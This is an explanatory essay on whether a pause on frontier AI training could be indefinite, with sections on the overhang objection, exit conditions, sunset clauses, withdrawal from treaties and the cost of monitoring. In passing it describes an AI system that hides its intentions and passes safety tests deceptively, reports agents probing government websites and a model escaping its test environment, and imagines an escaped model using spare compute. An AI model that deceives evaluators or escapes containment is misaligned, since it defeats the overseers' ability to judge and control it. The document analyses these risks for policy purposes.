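# Whether a pause on frontier AI could be indefinite rather than temporary

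## What an AI pause is and why its length matters to the overhang objection

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a halt to the training of more capable frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude today. A pause could happen through a law in one country, a treaty between several, or an agreement among AI companies. The idea became widely known in 2023, when thousands of scientists and business people signed an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking companies to stop for six months.

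People who favour a pause fear that AI will become more capable before anyone learns to understand and control it. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a joint statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes that risk. A pause would give governments time to write rules and researchers more time for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as humans intend.

Pacing means slowing AI development without halting it. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He believes that even an extra year or two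 could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers have the models of 2026 to study.

### Compute and algorithmic progress

Companies train a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data on thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run an AI system, and engineers often count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and the same budget buys more compute each year because chips keep improving.

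Algorithmic progress also matters. Researchers find better ways to build and train models, so the same capability needs less compute. Gains from chips and methods multiply. If chips provide twice as much compute per dollar and new methods halve the compute a task requires, the task costs a quarter as much.

Most proposals also use compute to define what a pause forbids. *Pause For Thought*, a post on Astral Codex Ten in which the blogger Scott Alexander summarizes a 2023 debate about pausing, reports some agreement among the participants on how this would work. Governments would ban models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example more than OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and would enforce the ban by tracking high-performance chips. Smaller models would remain legal or go through a regulator. The overhang objection starts from the fact that, under such a rule, people could keep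 using existing AI, chip factories would keep running, and researchers could still publish better methods.

### The objection and the reply

Overhang is the stock of unused means of making AI more capable (chips, algorithms, data, money) that builds up while something holds development back. As Astral Codex Ten describes the objection, a pause would slow algorithmic progress very slightly, because researchers would have fewer large models to test ideas on, and it would not slow hardware progress at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use everything that had accumulated, and capabilities would jump. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thinks gradual progress is safer because developers can find and fix faults in a fairly simple system before they build a stronger one. On this view, a pause that turned many small steps into one large step would do harm.

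The table illustrates the mechanism with invented figures. It assumes that chip performance per dollar doubles every year, and that methods double in efficiency every year in normal times but improve by only 50% a year during a pause. It gives the effective compute behind the largest model, with today's largest model set at 1.

| | Largest model, no pause | Largest model, three-year pause | What chips and methods would allow under the pause |
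|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one year | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| After two years | 16 | 1 | 9 |
| After three years, when the pause ends | 64 | 27 | 27 |

During the pause, the gap between the last two columns is the overhang. The pause delays AI in this example: after three years the largest model is at 27 instead of 64. But without a pause, each step is fourfold, and developers can study the models at 4 and 16 before they build the one at 64. With the three-year pause they go from 1 to 27 at once, and with a six-year pause they would go from 1 to 729. The example exaggerates how sudden the jump would be, because real companies would need months to train the new model, and perhaps how large it would be, because chip makers might invest less if their largest customers stopped buying. The objection still grows stronger as the pause gets longer, because the jump gets larger.

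Supporters of a long pause reply that overhang matters only if the pause ends. The figures in the last column can rise to 27 or 729 without changing any existing AI system as long as nobody trains the larger model, so the jump would never happen under a permanent pause.

This reply is logically sound, but it shifts the dispute from how fast chips improve to how long laws and treaties last. Even if no government lifts the pause, a treaty can lapse or a laboratory can secretly train a larger model, and the accumulated resources then come into use just the same. Being wrong about a pause's permanence would also have larger consequences, because a pause that fails after thirty years could leave a very large overhang, whereas one that ends after six months leaves a small one. According to Astral Codex Ten, most participants in the 2023 debate thought that any pause would have to be temporary,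 so most of them would have rejected the reply's assumption that a pause could last indefinitely.

### Four cases that people often confuse

**A pause with a fixed date** ends on a day known in advance. The standard example is the six-month pause that the 2023 letter called for. Such a pause will produce some overhang, which companies can prepare to use as soon as the pause ends. The end date holds only if nobody extends the pause.

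**A pause until a condition is met** ends when something becomes true, or when someone with authority declares that it has. OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026 after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), which made OpenAI the judge of whether the condition was met. Such a condition can take a week to satisfy or prove impossible, so the length of the pause depends on how demanding the condition is and who judges it.

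**An indefinite pause** has no fixed end date, so it may or may not be permanent. In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Companies could still sell access to their existing models.

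**A permanent pause** never ends, though lawmakers can only intend permanence because their successors can repeal what they pass. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Its own definition is wider and includes any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had made safety rules. A supporter and an opponent could therefore argue about "the pause" in this bill while one meant the permanent ban and the other meant the temporary halt.

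The reply to the overhang objection fully works only if the pause is permanent. An indefinite pause also has no end date, but it can end within a year. A pause's label also doesn't determine how long it will last. Legislators can renew a six-month moratorium every six months for a generation, and a pause that ends only when companies meet a certain condition amounts to a ban if no company can meet it.

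Matthew Barnett, who argued against a long pause in the 2023 debate, proposed a working definition based on a pause's effects rather than its label. He counts a pause as indefinite if legal restrictions delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a hands-off policy, and if they have no fixed, predictable end date. The restrictions need not last forever. A law that stops training for exactly fifteen years fails the second test. A ban with no end date fails the first if a new government repeals it after three years. So does one that lasts twenty years if advanced AI would have taken twelve years to arrive anyway, because the delay is then only eight years. A pause that lasts until a condition is met can pass both tests if the condition is hard enough to meet.

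Nobody can directly observe the delay in Barnett's definition, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened. Estimates of it can differ widely even for a short halt. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days from the group's model. The estimate is short because Anthropic's research would continue while the training run waited,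 though Lifland thinks it is somewhat too low.

Both judgements can be right, since six weeks is a real sacrifice of competitive position but may do little to delay the danger. A ten-year pause that stopped large training runs but left research alone would likewise delay advanced AI by less than ten years, because methods would keep improving. Those improvements would also add to the overhang. Halting research as well would slow that build-up, but governments would then have far more to police.

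### How things stand in December 2026

No law, treaty or industry agreement currently imposes a general halt on frontier training. Most of the pressure within the industry is for pacing. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by industry employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for it, and in September the four largest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Their leaders stop short of a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls one "both infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Individual companies have stopped temporarily on their own. Besides Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's halt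 in September, OpenAI had already paused frontier training in the summer after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Some researchers, including Hendrycks, want much more. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. President Trump, by contrast, said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes", and that month he and the companies' chief executives reached an accord based on voluntary safety standards with independent audits (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The Sanders-Casar bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

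### What a judge of a pause has to decide

Someone judging a proposed pause can first check its text for when the pause would end, on what condition, and who would decide that the condition had been met. They can then test the reply to the overhang objection, that overhang does no harm unless the pause ends, and ask what would happen to chips and methods in the meantime.

How much the answers matter depends on how long the pause is likely to last, whatever duration is written into it. How often have temporary bans on other technologies become lasting ones? How strong would the pressure from companies, voters and rival states be to resume or cheat? If a pause survived its first years, what would governments have to monitor and forbid to keep it going for decades as training became cheaper?

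If they could, would the lives lost and the other dangers faced because a pause went on too long outweigh the risk it removed? And who has the right to impose a pause with no end date on everyone, including people not yet born?

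## Reading when and how a proposed pause would end

How long a proposed pause would last, as written, depends on what it stops, what would end it, and who decides when it is over. Proposals called "pauses" differ widely on all three, and several of the best-known don't specify at least one.

### What the main proposals would stop, and until when

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for "at least 6 months", which set a minimum length but no end date. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, explained nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that people could keep using systems already on the market. The letter also said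 that powerful AI should be developed only once people are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable. Read strictly, this makes the end of the pause depend on a condition rather than a date. The laboratories themselves would have judged whether the condition was met, unless governments stepped in.

No major laboratory paused. When the six months ran out, the institute reported more than 30,000 signatures and turned to asking for laws in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Some supporters had seen the pause from the start as a stop-gap until stronger rules arrived. In a discussion of her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose objected that calling a pause a stop-gap does not ensure that stronger rules will follow. She said supporters should ask whether a pause would be worse than no pause if those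 rules never came.

A week after the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Time* magazine that six months was far too short. He wanted a moratorium on new large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would set a ceiling on training compute and lower it as methods improved. He named no condition for lifting the moratorium, though he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. The governments that had agreed to the moratorium would presumably decide when to end it.

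The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has a narrower target and clearer exit conditions. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. It does not name anyone to decide when both conditions have been met.

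A draft treaty from the same year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), comes much closer to something governments could sign. It would restrict large training runs and research that could lead to superintelligence. In an essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, describes it as aimed purely at halting further progress, with the US and China both joining willingly. The agreement would have no end date, but any member could leave after giving 12 months' notice.

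Scott Alexander describes a global pause lasting decades in *Against SURA* (October 2026). SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a strategy he opposes. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander still considers a global pause ("Plan A") the best outcome but doubts that it will happen. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says that everyone, including governments, would have to agree to the pause. He also includes an option to "fortify" it, which matters for its length because measures that make a pause harder to break can also make it harder to lift.

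Alexander's fallback, Plan C, contains a very different kind of pause. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that care most about alignment race to build a lead, stop together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, and use the lead to make one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. The rivals' progress therefore ends the pause, whether or not the safety work has succeeded. With leads of only a few months, the pause could be very short.

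In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends another version that depends on what rivals do. One company would halt its capabilities work on terms it defines itself, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others did not follow. The company would have to judge whether its example was working, and Irving admits that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

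Two proposals from company leaders contain no general halt. Amodei's pacing plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, which would need government support because parts of such an agreement are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed only to the first step. Because training would not stop, nobody would have to decide when to restart it, but the evaluators would still have to judge whether each model had had enough time.

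In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would evolve, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. If no laboratory could do so, development beyond that limit would stop until one could. The plan could therefore produce an indefinite pause, although Altman and Brockman present it as an alternative to pausing.

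### What happens if nobody decides

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it. Legislators can also write a rule that continues the measure until someone lifts it. Two pauses that differ only in this respect could forbid the same training runs and schedule the same review after three years. If the review ended without a decision, the pause with the sunset clause would end and the other would continue.

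An invented example shows when this matters. Suppose five governments review a pause, and each independently has an 80% chance of wanting to keep it. The table gives the chance that the pause survives the review.

| What a change to the default requires | Pause lapses unless renewed | Pause continues unless lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the five governments | 94% | 94% |
| All five governments | 33% | more than 99.9% |

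If a simple majority decides and everyone votes, the default makes no difference. It becomes decisive when the rules demand unanimity, because a single government can then end a pause that needs renewal or prolong one that continues until members vote to end it. Real governments influence one another, so the exact percentages mean little. But treaty members often need broad agreement to act, and a legislature can fail to vote because it is deadlocked or busy with something else. The United States banned certain semi-automatic rifles in 1994 under a law with a ten-year sunset clause. Congress did not renew it, so the ban ended in 2004 without a repeal.

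How long a pause is likely to last also depends on how often it must be renewed. A pause with one-year terms needs 29 renewals to last thirty years, while one with five-year terms needs five. If every renewal had a 95% chance of passing, the pause with one-year terms would have a 23% chance of lasting thirty years, and the one with five-year terms would have a 77% chance.

A sunset clause does not guarantee that a pause will be temporary. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

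*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how such treaties might end, considers a similar design for AI, with a fixed term followed by a conference where members vote on an extension. This is simple to write, and it could serve while negotiators work out more detailed conditions for relaxing the limits. But everyone knows the date of the vote in advance, so anyone with a stake in the result can concentrate their lobbying on it. Supporters of a pause may still want an expiry date. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses as one way to stop the institutions that enforce a pause from becoming entrenched.

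A treaty can also end for one member at a time. Scher and colleagues took the phrase "unlimited duration" from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they point out that such agreements do not necessarily last forever, because they usually let members withdraw. Their draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, as the Outer Space Treaty does. Negotiators could choose a shorter period, but four months would be fairly short. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* places it at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined in 2010. Notice gives the remaining members time to respond before a departing country can build up its chips and start a large training run.

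Leaving the draft treaty would not free a country to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues fear that one departure could set off a race, and they hold that neither members nor outsiders may be allowed to build it, so the remaining members could still act against a country that tried. Members could also dispute whether a country had left at all. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's announced withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003 as legitimate. A clause requiring "12 months' notice" therefore sets when a government's membership would end, but not when it could lawfully resume training.

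### Whether anyone could prove that a new system is safe

Many proposals make the end of a pause conditional on safety. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that this condition would make extending the pause the default, even if everyone intended it to be temporary.

Barnett's argument starts from the failure that many people worried about AI fear most, that a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. Such a system would behave well in tests in order to be approved, so its results would look the same as a safe system's. Without a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, Barnett saw no way to tell the two apart with certainty. If governments required companies to prove safety before resuming, he did not expect any company to do so within six months, and he doubted that decades would be enough. Reviewers would find the proof missing each time,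 and the pause would continue. He also argued that the growing overhang would make governments more reluctant to lift the pause the longer it lasted, because they could foresee the jump in capabilities that would follow.

An example, again with invented figures, shows how much depends on the word "prove". Suppose that examiners initially put the chance that a new model is deceptive at 10%, and that 99% of honest models pass their test. If 90% of deceptive models also pass, a pass lowers the chance of deception only to about 9%. If better interpretability tools mean that only 10% of deceptive models pass, a pass lowers it to about 1%. Further independent tests could lower it more, but never to zero. A rule that demands proof would therefore keep the pause in place under either test, while a rule that accepts a 2% risk would end it only under the better test.

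Barnett's argument is very strong against a literal demand for proof, but it weakens the less a proposal demands. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for confidence, and those of the 2025 statement for broad scientific consensus. Both standards could be met while some risk remained, but not quickly if the methods for detecting deception stayed poor, as people who favour pausing have conceded. Holden Karnofsky, who would support a global pause if everyone shared his views, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that even decades of effort might not be enough to prepare for the risks. He thought alignment needed breakthroughs and saw no way to predict when they would come.

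Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, doubts that a stop would last extremely long. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) reasons that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think, and that there is little reason to trust today's society with the decision more than a later one. She is writing about whether people would still want AI, whereas Barnett is writing about whether they could satisfy a rule. Both questions matter if a government wants to resume but cannot pass its own test, because it could then rewrite the test. A demand for proof would then hold only as long as governments were content with it, and the pause would end when they amended it, possibly with the safety problem unsolved.

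David Manheim, who also took part in the 2023 debate, questioned a different step in Barnett's reasoning. Barnett treats lifting the pause as a single decision about advanced AI in general. Manheim replied that regulators could allow specific systems as developers showed them to be safe, while keeping the general prohibition. A developer would need evidence about only one system and one set of uses. That evidence might be fairly easy to supply for a model that only predicts protein shapes, since such a model has no plans that it could conceal and little ability to carry any out.

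Manheim's reply works well for narrow systems, so people could still get some of AI's benefits during a long pause. It works less well for the most capable general systems. These might deceive an examiner, so Barnett's difficulty still fully applies when a developer asks permission to train one. A pause with exceptions could therefore end within a few years for most kinds of AI but last indefinitely for the most capable general systems, which a pause on frontier AI is meant to stop. That would depend largely on how regulators handled intermediate cases, such as a somewhat stronger version of a general model that people had used for years without trouble.

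### Planning for approval as well as prohibition

Carlsmith calls stopping dangerous development "red-lighting" and approving further development once it is safe enough "green-lighting". He thinks a plan for restraining AI should usually provide for both. The most extreme plans shut down nearly all AI development and leave the question of restarting until later.

He also thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers solve alignment, after which the old race resumes. He would prefer a series of stages, with developers having to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before going on. The restraints would still apply at the next level. Those in charge could adjust the standard as circumstances changed. For instance, they might accept more risk from an approved project if secret or foreign projects were catching up than they would with a secure lead. There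 could still be a long pause at one stage if researchers found its standard very hard to meet.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to plan from the start how further development would be approved. He expects a ban lasting several decades to be hard to sustain, so he thinks researchers should use the time to study alignment on real AI systems, and the rules must permit that work. He also thinks governments are less likely to adopt a plan that offers no route to further development. He criticises supporters of restraint who would wait for a formal proof or near-total consensus. Because waiting is also dangerous, he thinks the decision to continue a pause should weigh the benefits of further delay against its harms.

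Within one country, a company could seek approval by submitting a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its next step is safe, to a government body that builds no AI itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which makes no aircraft, certifies them in much the same way. The company's methods would stay confidential, and companies would continue to compete.

The same procedure is much harder to set up between rival states. Suppose the United States wanted an international body to approve its next model. The safety case might reveal how the model worked, and American officials would assume that some of the body's staff would pass this to China. Any secret project that obtained the methods would advance faster, so the pause could not hold for as long. Carlsmith considers having the members share their methods openly, but the leading country would then give up its lead in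 algorithms. He also mentions AI-assisted checks and more neutral evaluators, without claiming that either would work. Negotiators who found no solution might settle for a treaty that contains a prohibition but no approval procedure. An international pause is therefore more likely than a domestic one to begin without a workable way to end.

People who are very pessimistic about alignment, or who fear that alignment research will itself produce more capable AI, can argue that governments should stop everything first and discuss approval once the situation is stable. Carlsmith accepts that a pure prohibition could be worthwhile at the outset if the danger were extreme or a more complicated arrangement proved unworkable. But its supporters couldn't then cite the text as evidence that the prohibition was temporary, because nobody would yet have designed the procedure for ending it.

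### A checklist for reading a proposal

The checklist below can be used on any proposed pause. The right-hand column applies it to the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

| What to look for | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|
| What stops? | The development of superintelligence. The text gives no compute limit, so a law would have to define which training runs count. |
| What ends the stop? | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, together with strong public support. Either one alone is not enough. |
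| Who decides? | The text names nobody. |
| What happens if nobody decides? | The prohibition continues. |
| Could anyone meet the condition? | Possibly. Consensus demands less than proof, but a large minority of doubtful scientists could prevent it. |
| Can regulators approve development in stages? | Systems short of superintelligence fall outside the prohibition. The text describes no stages for superintelligence itself. |
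| Can a party leave? | The text has no withdrawal clause, because it is a public appeal. A treaty based on it would need one. |

Lawmakers who turned the statement into law could keep its two conditions and still greatly change how long the prohibition is likely to last. For example, if they measured scientific consensus by surveying AI researchers, they could reasonably define "broad" as 65% agreement or as 95%, and the prohibition might end decades later with the 95% threshold.

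## Testing the reply that overhang matters only if the pause ends

Written out as an argument, the reply that overhang matters only if the pause ends has three premises:

1. Spare chips, better methods and unspent money do no harm until someone uses them to build more capable AI.
2. While the pause is in force, nobody does.
3. The pause will stay in force permanently.

If all three premises are true, overhang does no harm. The argument is valid, so a critic has to show that at least one of them is false.

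Hardly anyone defends the third premise outright. *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), a post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, states the reply most clearly. If a limit on training compute is stable and laboratories cannot evade it, it doesn't matter what they would do without it. The post does not predict that any limit will be that stable. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide pause, adopts a weaker premise. It wants nobody to resume until there is a broad consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. Holly Elmore, who leads the group's American branch, comes closest to defending a permanent pause. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she says people could use the time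 to make sure that the pause "never ends", if that seemed best. But she thinks researchers would probably find a safe way to build AI, and then the pause would end.

In PauseAI's version of this reply, overhang might do no harm even after the pause, because developers would by then know how to make stronger systems safe. But the consensus on safety would rest on tests of models roughly today's size, and the first new model after a long pause could use hundreds of times as much effective compute. PauseAI would narrow this gap by letting regulators approve some larger training runs during the pause, so that researchers could learn from them.

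The second premise is also too strong if the pause covers only training. Cheaper chips let people run existing models for longer and in greater numbers, and some models give better answers when they have more computing time. A reader of the AI Impacts post pointed out that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight. Under a cap on training, anyone who has a copy of a model can still use the spare capacity, and so can a model that has escaped its developers' control. Some of the overhang therefore comes into use during the pause, even if the pause is permanent.

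### Why a long pause is not enough

Once the third premise is uncertain, the reply becomes a claim about probability:

expected harm from overhang = chance that the pause ends × harm if it ends

The reply is right that overhang doesn't matter if a pause is permanent, because the chance of the pause ending is then zero. A pause that is merely long may have a small chance of ending in any one year, but the harm if it ends grows as the overhang builds up.

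In an illustrative model where a pause has the same chance of ending every year, a lower chance means a longer pause and a larger build-up. At 20% a year the pause lasts five years on average, and at 5% it lasts twenty. For the build-up, the model uses a figure PauseAI quotes from Nora Belrose, that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. The figure is several years old and leaves out better methods, so the true build-up could be much larger.

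| Yearly chance of ending | Average length | Hardware build-up after that time | Chance of ending within 20 years | Average jump over 20 years | Average jump over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 4-fold | 99% | 1.9 doublings | 2.0 doublings |
| 5% | 20 years | 256-fold | 64% | 2.3 doublings | 5.8 doublings |
| 1% | 100 years | unknown (the trend could hardly last that long) | 18% | 0.7 doublings | 3.7 doublings |

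The last two columns show each possible jump multiplied by its chance of happening, with a pause still in force counted as no jump. This calculation assumes that every doubling is equally harmful.

Over twenty years, a pause with a 5% yearly chance of ending produces a slightly larger jump on average than one with a 20% chance. It ends less often, but far more has accumulated when it does. A pause with a 1% chance produces a much smaller average jump than either. Over fifty years, though, even the 1% pause produces a larger average jump than the 20% pause, which usually collapses within a few years. Any fixed yearly chance, however small, ends the pause eventually, so lowering it mostly delays the end and allows a bigger build-up.

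Harm may not grow evenly with each doubling. If only jumps of 16-fold or more were dangerous, hardware progress alone would take ten years of pause to produce a dangerous one. A pause with a 20% chance of ending each year lasts that long about 11% of the time, and one with a 5% chance about 60% of the time. But the model leaves out what researchers learn during the pause, which could make a large jump after twenty years safer than a small one after five. The figures therefore show only that durability alone does not reduce the harm from overhang, not that a fragile pause is better than a durable one.

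The reply is much stronger if a pause becomes more secure as it ages, perhaps because voters get used to it and the companies that opposed it move into other work. Suppose the chance of the pause ending is 20% in the first year and halves every year after that. The pause then has about a 65% chance of never ending. If it does end, there is about an 80% chance that it ends in the first two years, when little overhang has built up. A supporter who relies on permanence therefore needs evidence that surviving one year makes a pause more likely to survive the next. The history of other bans is one possible source.

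### Whether the jump would match the build-up

A 256-fold build-up in hardware need not produce a 256-fold jump when a pause ends. AI Impacts contrasts two scenarios. In one, laboratories quickly catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays everything by three years. AI Impacts expects something in between but doesn't specify where. Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one, and a pause would slow that learning. It would also slow the flow of money and staff that AI products bring in to support further progress.

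*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023, argues that the jump after a pause would be small. A pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that goes into AI, so chip makers would invest less and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the remaining work also has to happen in sequence, and money cannot speed it up much. The essay adds that safety researchers lose working time with the strongest models only if developers use up the overhang faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. If progress through the dangerous range would have taken two years without a pause, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most, to make matters much worse.

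A commenter on the essay gave the example of a three-year pause. Nvidia would release three new generations of chips, each four times as fast as the last, for a 64-fold gain. Better methods would give another 64-fold gain, and training budgets that doubled each year would give an 8-fold gain. Multiplied together, these come to about 32,000-fold. The essay's author objected that the example assumes chip makers ignore demand when they plan.

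The example's hardware figure is too high in any case, because Nvidia took about two years to move from one of those generations to the next. At the rate PauseAI quotes, hardware improves only 2.3-fold in three years. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a 27-fold reduction over three years. Together these give about a 60-fold gain, or 500-fold with the commenter's growth in budgets. That is far below 32,000-fold but still a large jump, and better methods account for most of it.

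Elmore also points to research by AI Impacts, which looked for overhangs in other technologies and did not really find any. The land speed record comes fairly close. It rose little between 1939 and the early 1960s, then climbed quickly once drivers could use jet engines developed for aircraft. The lack of a clear precedent is some reason to expect a smaller jump than the arithmetic suggests, but a weak one, because very few technologies have had a main ingredient that kept improving this fast while the law forbade its most important use. *Cruxes for overhang* also expresses doubt that good historical comparisons exist.

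### How overhang affects the length of a pause

The yearly-chance model treats the chance that a pause ends and the size of the overhang as separate, but each affects the other. Barnett argues that governments will hesitate to lift a pause when they can foresee a jump, which implies that overhang makes a pause last longer. If this were the only effect, a larger overhang would be less likely to matter, because the pause would be less likely to end.

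The same build-up makes breaking the pause more rewarding, because a country or company that cheats can go further and get there sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two rival countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, so the visible gap between them stays the same. If the trailing country secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. But installed compute keeps doubling every six months in the model, so a secret project that starts one year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7.

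That catch-up time is also the time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond. As it shrinks, inspectors must work more intensively to deter a secret project, which makes monitoring more expensive. Eventually monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months, even though neither country has cheated and the gap has not changed. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, monitoring becomes too expensive after 10.9 months.

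These dates are not forecasts, because Gan had no evidence to guide the choice of values that the two countries place on survival and control. The model also assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen position is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower who cheated from the first day would pass that position but still reach the final milestone after the leader, who would restart on schedule after three years. If only reaching the final milestone first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating. The direction of the effect is better supported than its timing, because as long as chip stocks grow, a secret project that starts later will have more compute available.

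The fear that Barnett describes can make this second effect worse. In Gan's model, the threat of the other country restarting too deters cheating. A government that believes a restart would be catastrophic may prefer to do nothing, and a rival who expects that has little reason to comply. Gan also runs a version based on the risk estimates of the AI Futures Project, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level the leader would rather keep waiting than respond, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Six months of safety research lower the danger enough to make the threat believable, but after 10.4 months monitoring becomes too expensive again.

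Overhang may therefore affect how a pause ends more than whether it ends. It makes governments less willing to lift the pause by agreement, and it makes a secret or open breach more tempting. How tempting a breach is depends on the military and commercial value of the next systems, but growing overhang makes a breach more likely relative to an agreed end, and a breach is the ending governments are least able to control.

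### Ending by decision or by collapse

A pause can end in ways other than an expiry date or an exit condition. AI Impacts also lists a court ruling, and a repeal after public opinion changes or a rival makes an alarming advance. Laboratories might also evade the rule. The size of the jump depends most on whether anyone can still control the pace of development afterwards.

Governments that end a pause deliberately can release the overhang gradually, for example by approving larger training runs in stages, as Carlsmith suggests. If hardware had built up 256-fold after twenty years and governments let training compute grow fourfold a year, developers would use up the build-up in about five years, allowing for continued hardware progress. During that time they would build a series of intermediate models, which, according to the overhang objection, a pause would prevent.

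Spare compute can even help with safety if the restart is orderly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a laboratory that normally uses half of its compute to improve its models. If its total compute quadruples during a one-year delay, it can then follow its original schedule, exactly a year late, with one eighth of its compute. It can use the rest of the usual half, three eighths of the total, for safety research. This extra safety research is possible only because the laboratory develops its models more slowly than it could.

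If a pause collapses, no one can insist that developers stop to study intermediate models. If a secret project comes to light, for example, its rivals have strong reason to use all their chips and methods at once, and a developer who stops to do this risks falling behind.

Some endings are hard to classify. A court that strikes down a pause acts lawfully and openly, but the limit could disappear overnight with nothing to replace it. Scher and colleagues describe another case, in which leaders suspect a covert project and have to weigh the danger of keeping the agreement while someone else builds superintelligence against the danger of cancelling it and building superintelligence themselves. Cancelling would formally be a decision, but they would be making it during a race to build superintelligence.

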